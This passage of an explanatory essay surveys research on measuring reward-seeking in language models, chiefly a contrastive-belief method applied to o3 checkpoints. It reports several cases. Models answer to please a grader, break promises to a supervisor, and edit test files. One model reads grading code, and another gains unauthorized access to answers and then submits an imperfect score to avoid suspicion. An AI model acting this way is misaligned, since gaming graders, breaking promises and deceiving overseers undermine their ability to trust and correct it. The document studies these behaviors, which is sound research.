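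One of their theorems bears directly on reward. Suppose a decision *D* affects an outcome *T* only by way of *S*, so that once *S* is known, *D* gives no further information about *T*. Then

$$\text{MEG}_T(D) \le \text{MEG}_S(D)$$

If a coding model's program affects its reward only through whether the tests pass, the model's score for pursuing passed tests will be at least as high as its score for pursuing reward. Such scores therefore can't show that the model pursues passed tests for the sake of reward. To test that, an experimenter would have to change how the test results affect reward.

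The score also depends on what the experimenter measures. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model on the text it writes. In one of their simulations, a policy that could reach any of several goal squares appeared strongly directed at only the nearest ones. A high score can therefore suggest a narrower goal than the one used in training.

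A different measure takes the goal as given and asks how much of its ability a model uses. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of ability} - \text{random result}}$$

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them with an unreliable instrument. Its goal-directedness was its improvement over random choices, as a fraction of the improvement its measuring skill allowed. If random choices gave 15 centimeters, and the model's skill allowed 17 but it built only 16, it would score 0.5. Most of the models tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, but much more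 capable models have since replaced them. The score can't distinguish a model that builds a tall tower because the user asked for one from a model that does so because it expects a grader to reward it.

Some researchers have also looked inside models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model moving through a grid toward a goal. The model's internal activity contained a rough map of its own position and the goal's, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. They conclude that behavior alone is not enough to characterize how a system pursues its objectives. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because researchers who look inside a system also have to decide what counts as a goal. That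 objection applies more to the label "goal" than to experimental results such as the CoinRun network going through the wall.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

An experimenter can change what a language model has learned about its grader and see whether its behavior changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on this idea. It defines a model as seeking reward insofar as the model has some representation of its grader and acts differently depending on what it believes will score well. A "belief" here only has to be information the model uses when it acts.

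Some models already reason openly about graders. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also included what looked like stray data showing that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4, as Højmark and colleagues report.

A model's written reasoning is a poor basis for measuring whether it pursues reward, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of runs but acted to suit the grader in 39% to 42%. A monitor of the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training runs, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

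Another drawback of stating the grader's preference in the prompt is that a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. In one run, a model said it should follow the user because graders would reward that. It chose to act as a model loyal to users would, but it did so to get reward.

Højmark and colleagues taught models the grader's preferences through further training. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, that treated it as true. The documents described what various parties wanted but never how AI models behaved, so the models had no example to imitate.

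The beliefs mostly concerned harmless choices of programming style: whether to build a list compactly or with an explicit loop, use single or double quotation marks, and catch errors or let the program stop. The researchers set the grader against the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law on code style, which they expected to matter least.

An early version of the test taught only one party's preference, and it failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required compact lists, decided that the leadership must agree with the law, and used them. A model that learned only the grader's preference might similarly conclude that users shared it. The final version teaches two preferences at once and makes them conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader *G* prefers feature *f* and another party *D* prefers its opposite,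 written ¬*f*. A second copy learns the reverse. If *R* is how often a copy's code shows the feature, then

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Suppose *f* is the compact list. If the first copy uses it in 90% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the other party would have a negative gap.

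A feature that already appears in nearly every program has little room to become more common. To compare features, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds before subtracting:

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f), \qquad \text{logit}\,R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$$

On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts for 0.70, more than the 0.41 for a rise from 50% to 60%.

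### The grader's growing influence on o3

OpenAI supplied four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at improving capabilities and included no safety training. Each version required 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. The researchers tested every copy on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten sets also involved an ethical choice, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

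Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest version to the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between users, leadership and the law stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If later versions had simply become more obedient to any documents they read, those gaps should have grown too. The grader's gap rose clearly against every opposing party on short programming problems and on a test about keeping promises, but on two other sets the rise was smaller and sometimes absent.

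Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations for the rise, including that later versions absorb documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them. They found none adequate. The gaps between the other parties stayed flat, but this does less to rule out explanations specific to graders. If later versions recalled facts about graders more readily because they had spent longer being graded, only the gaps involving the grader would grow.

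The most striking results concern honesty. In the test called Broken Promises Coding, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its programming task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another had learned the opposite. They broke the promise at these rates:

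| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grows from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late version. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before learning from the documents. Documents in which the grader rewards finishing therefore changed its behavior little, while those in which the grader rewards honesty removed most of the promise-breaking. Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, perhaps because they discussed honesty at length. The gap was also small for the early version and large for the late one in a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report.

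The copies differ only in what the documents taught them, so the experiment shows that the late version's beliefs about the grader and the leadership causally affect its honesty. The direction of the change shows that the grader has more influence. The late version went against the leadership in most runs under both conditions, so neither a general preference for honesty nor one for finishing tasks can explain its behavior.

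This result comes from one training run of one family of models, and the earlier test of Olmo found no such increase. The tasks were mostly short, and o3 is much less capable than the models available at the end of 2026. The method also requires changing the model to study it. Højmark and colleagues have some evidence that the documents changed only the intended beliefs, but they did not broadly compare the original and altered models on unrelated tasks. They needed many attempts to make the method work, so a gap of zero in a new model might mean only that the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

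### Checks on models with known dispositions

To check that the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. One learned to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the test correctly identified the favored party every time. For example, when the grader-pleasing version had to choose between the grader and the user, the gap was 81 points on whether to use compact lists or loops.

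The test did less well elsewhere. On three of the four sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the test, because gpt-oss-120b favored graders to begin with and the training to please users had worked least well. This version still leaned more toward the user than the original model did. A gap in the grader's favor therefore does not reliably show which party a model puts first. Growth in that gap during training is better evidence that the grader's influence has grown.

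Another check used models that Redwood Research had trained separately. Redwood rewarded two models for passing programming tests without checking how they passed, and both learned to edit the test files. The table gives the average gap in the grader's favor against the three other parties, for compact lists and loops:

| Model | Before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
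| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b responded more strongly to the training and reasoned more openly about reward. The documents did not mention editing test files, so the larger gap suggests that the models had learned something broader than one trick. How much broader is unclear, because every task in this check involved writing code.

### Cheating without caring about the grader

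Editing a test file is specification gaming, and a system can do it without reward-seeking. A model might have learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" whenever it meets one, with no representation of who checks the result. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Armstrong and Mindermann mention, a system scored highly by crashing around in circles instead of finishing the course. A reward-seeker, in turn, can behave perfectly well when it expects the grader to reward good behavior. The CoinRun network did neither:

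| Behavior | Example | Reward earned | Requires beliefs about a grader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing the wrong goal in new conditions | Running past the coin | Low | No |
| Specification gaming | Crashing a boat in circles for points | High | No |
| Reward-seeking | Answering 4 when the user wants an odd number | High, if the model is right about the grader | Yes |

This difference affects what further training can fix. Placing a few coins at random taught the CoinRun network to seek coins, because running right no longer earned points in those levels. Developers can't separate reward-seeking from reward in the same way. If they change the grader to penalize some bad behavior, a reward-seeking model that correctly anticipates the new grader will stop that behavior and score well, but it will still be seeking reward.

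Turner's prediction is about "reward optimizers", a narrower category than systems that seek reward. To refute it, a system would have to put reward before the task in a wide range of settings without being taught to, and also try to influence the reward signal.

The late version of o3 meets part of this description. When it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished, it kept its promise and gave up the task in 91% of runs. It worked out what the grader would reward and did that, although the documents neither told it to maximize reward nor showed another model doing so. But the evidence comes from only two tests of honesty, not a wide range of settings, and the model did not try to change its reward.

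Other incidents come closer to interfering with the grader. On tests meant to reveal reward-seeking, versions of o3 searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of runs, though reading it is not the same as altering it. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This was an attempt to deceive an overseer, but one case is weak evidence of how often a model would do it.

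Turner supports the prediction with a 2024 Anthropic study in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong tendency to tamper in that model, but it doesn't show that the model ignored what its grader rewarded. Turner acknowledged that nobody had experimental data on reward optimization without tampering, though the contrasting documents now provide some.

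An incentive to tamper is also not evidence that a model will respond to it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) works out conditions under which controlling the reward channel earns strictly more reward than concentrating on the task. These conditions might hold when a model's evaluation of its own work determines its reward. Whether a trained model then tampers depends on what it has learned, as Turner argued about the robot and its button.

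Turner has also asked whether reward optimization would appear in a model that had never been trained on text about AI systems chasing reward. The o3 results don't settle this. The grader's influence grew during reinforcement learning, so this training contributed to it. But the training may have either created the tendency or strengthened a role that the model had already learned from such text.

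### Reward as an end or a means

A model might choose what the grader rewards because it values a high score for its own sake. Or it might want to protect some other goal that it expects training to change if it scores low. Højmark and colleagues count both motives as reward-seeking, and their test can't distinguish them because both lead the model to make the same choice.

A model that values approval for its own sake would differ from one that seeks reward to protect another goal mainly in what it does when pleasing the grader stops being useful. The first might go on seeking approval, while the second would have no reason to please a grader that can no longer affect its goal. To test this, an experimenter would have to convince the model that its score had no further consequences, which is difficult if the model suspects it is being tested.

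Another approach is to offer a high score that the model can get only by plainly exposing its motives, as the request for an odd number did. A model that cared only about its current score would take it, while a model protecting a long-term goal might decline because being caught could lead its developers to retrain it. The answer of 4 fits the first motive better. But a model with a long-term goal could also answer 4 if it expected nobody to retrain it over something so trivial, and this version of o3 had not yet had any safety training that might teach it to hide such behavior.

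Evidence about how a model reasons over longer periods could help show whether it pursues reward or another goal. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published by Apollo Research in October 2026, reports such reasoning in another language model. A model must be able to reason this way before it can deliberately use reward to protect a goal from training. The same reasoning could also lead a model to cooperate with training if it wanted to become more useful.
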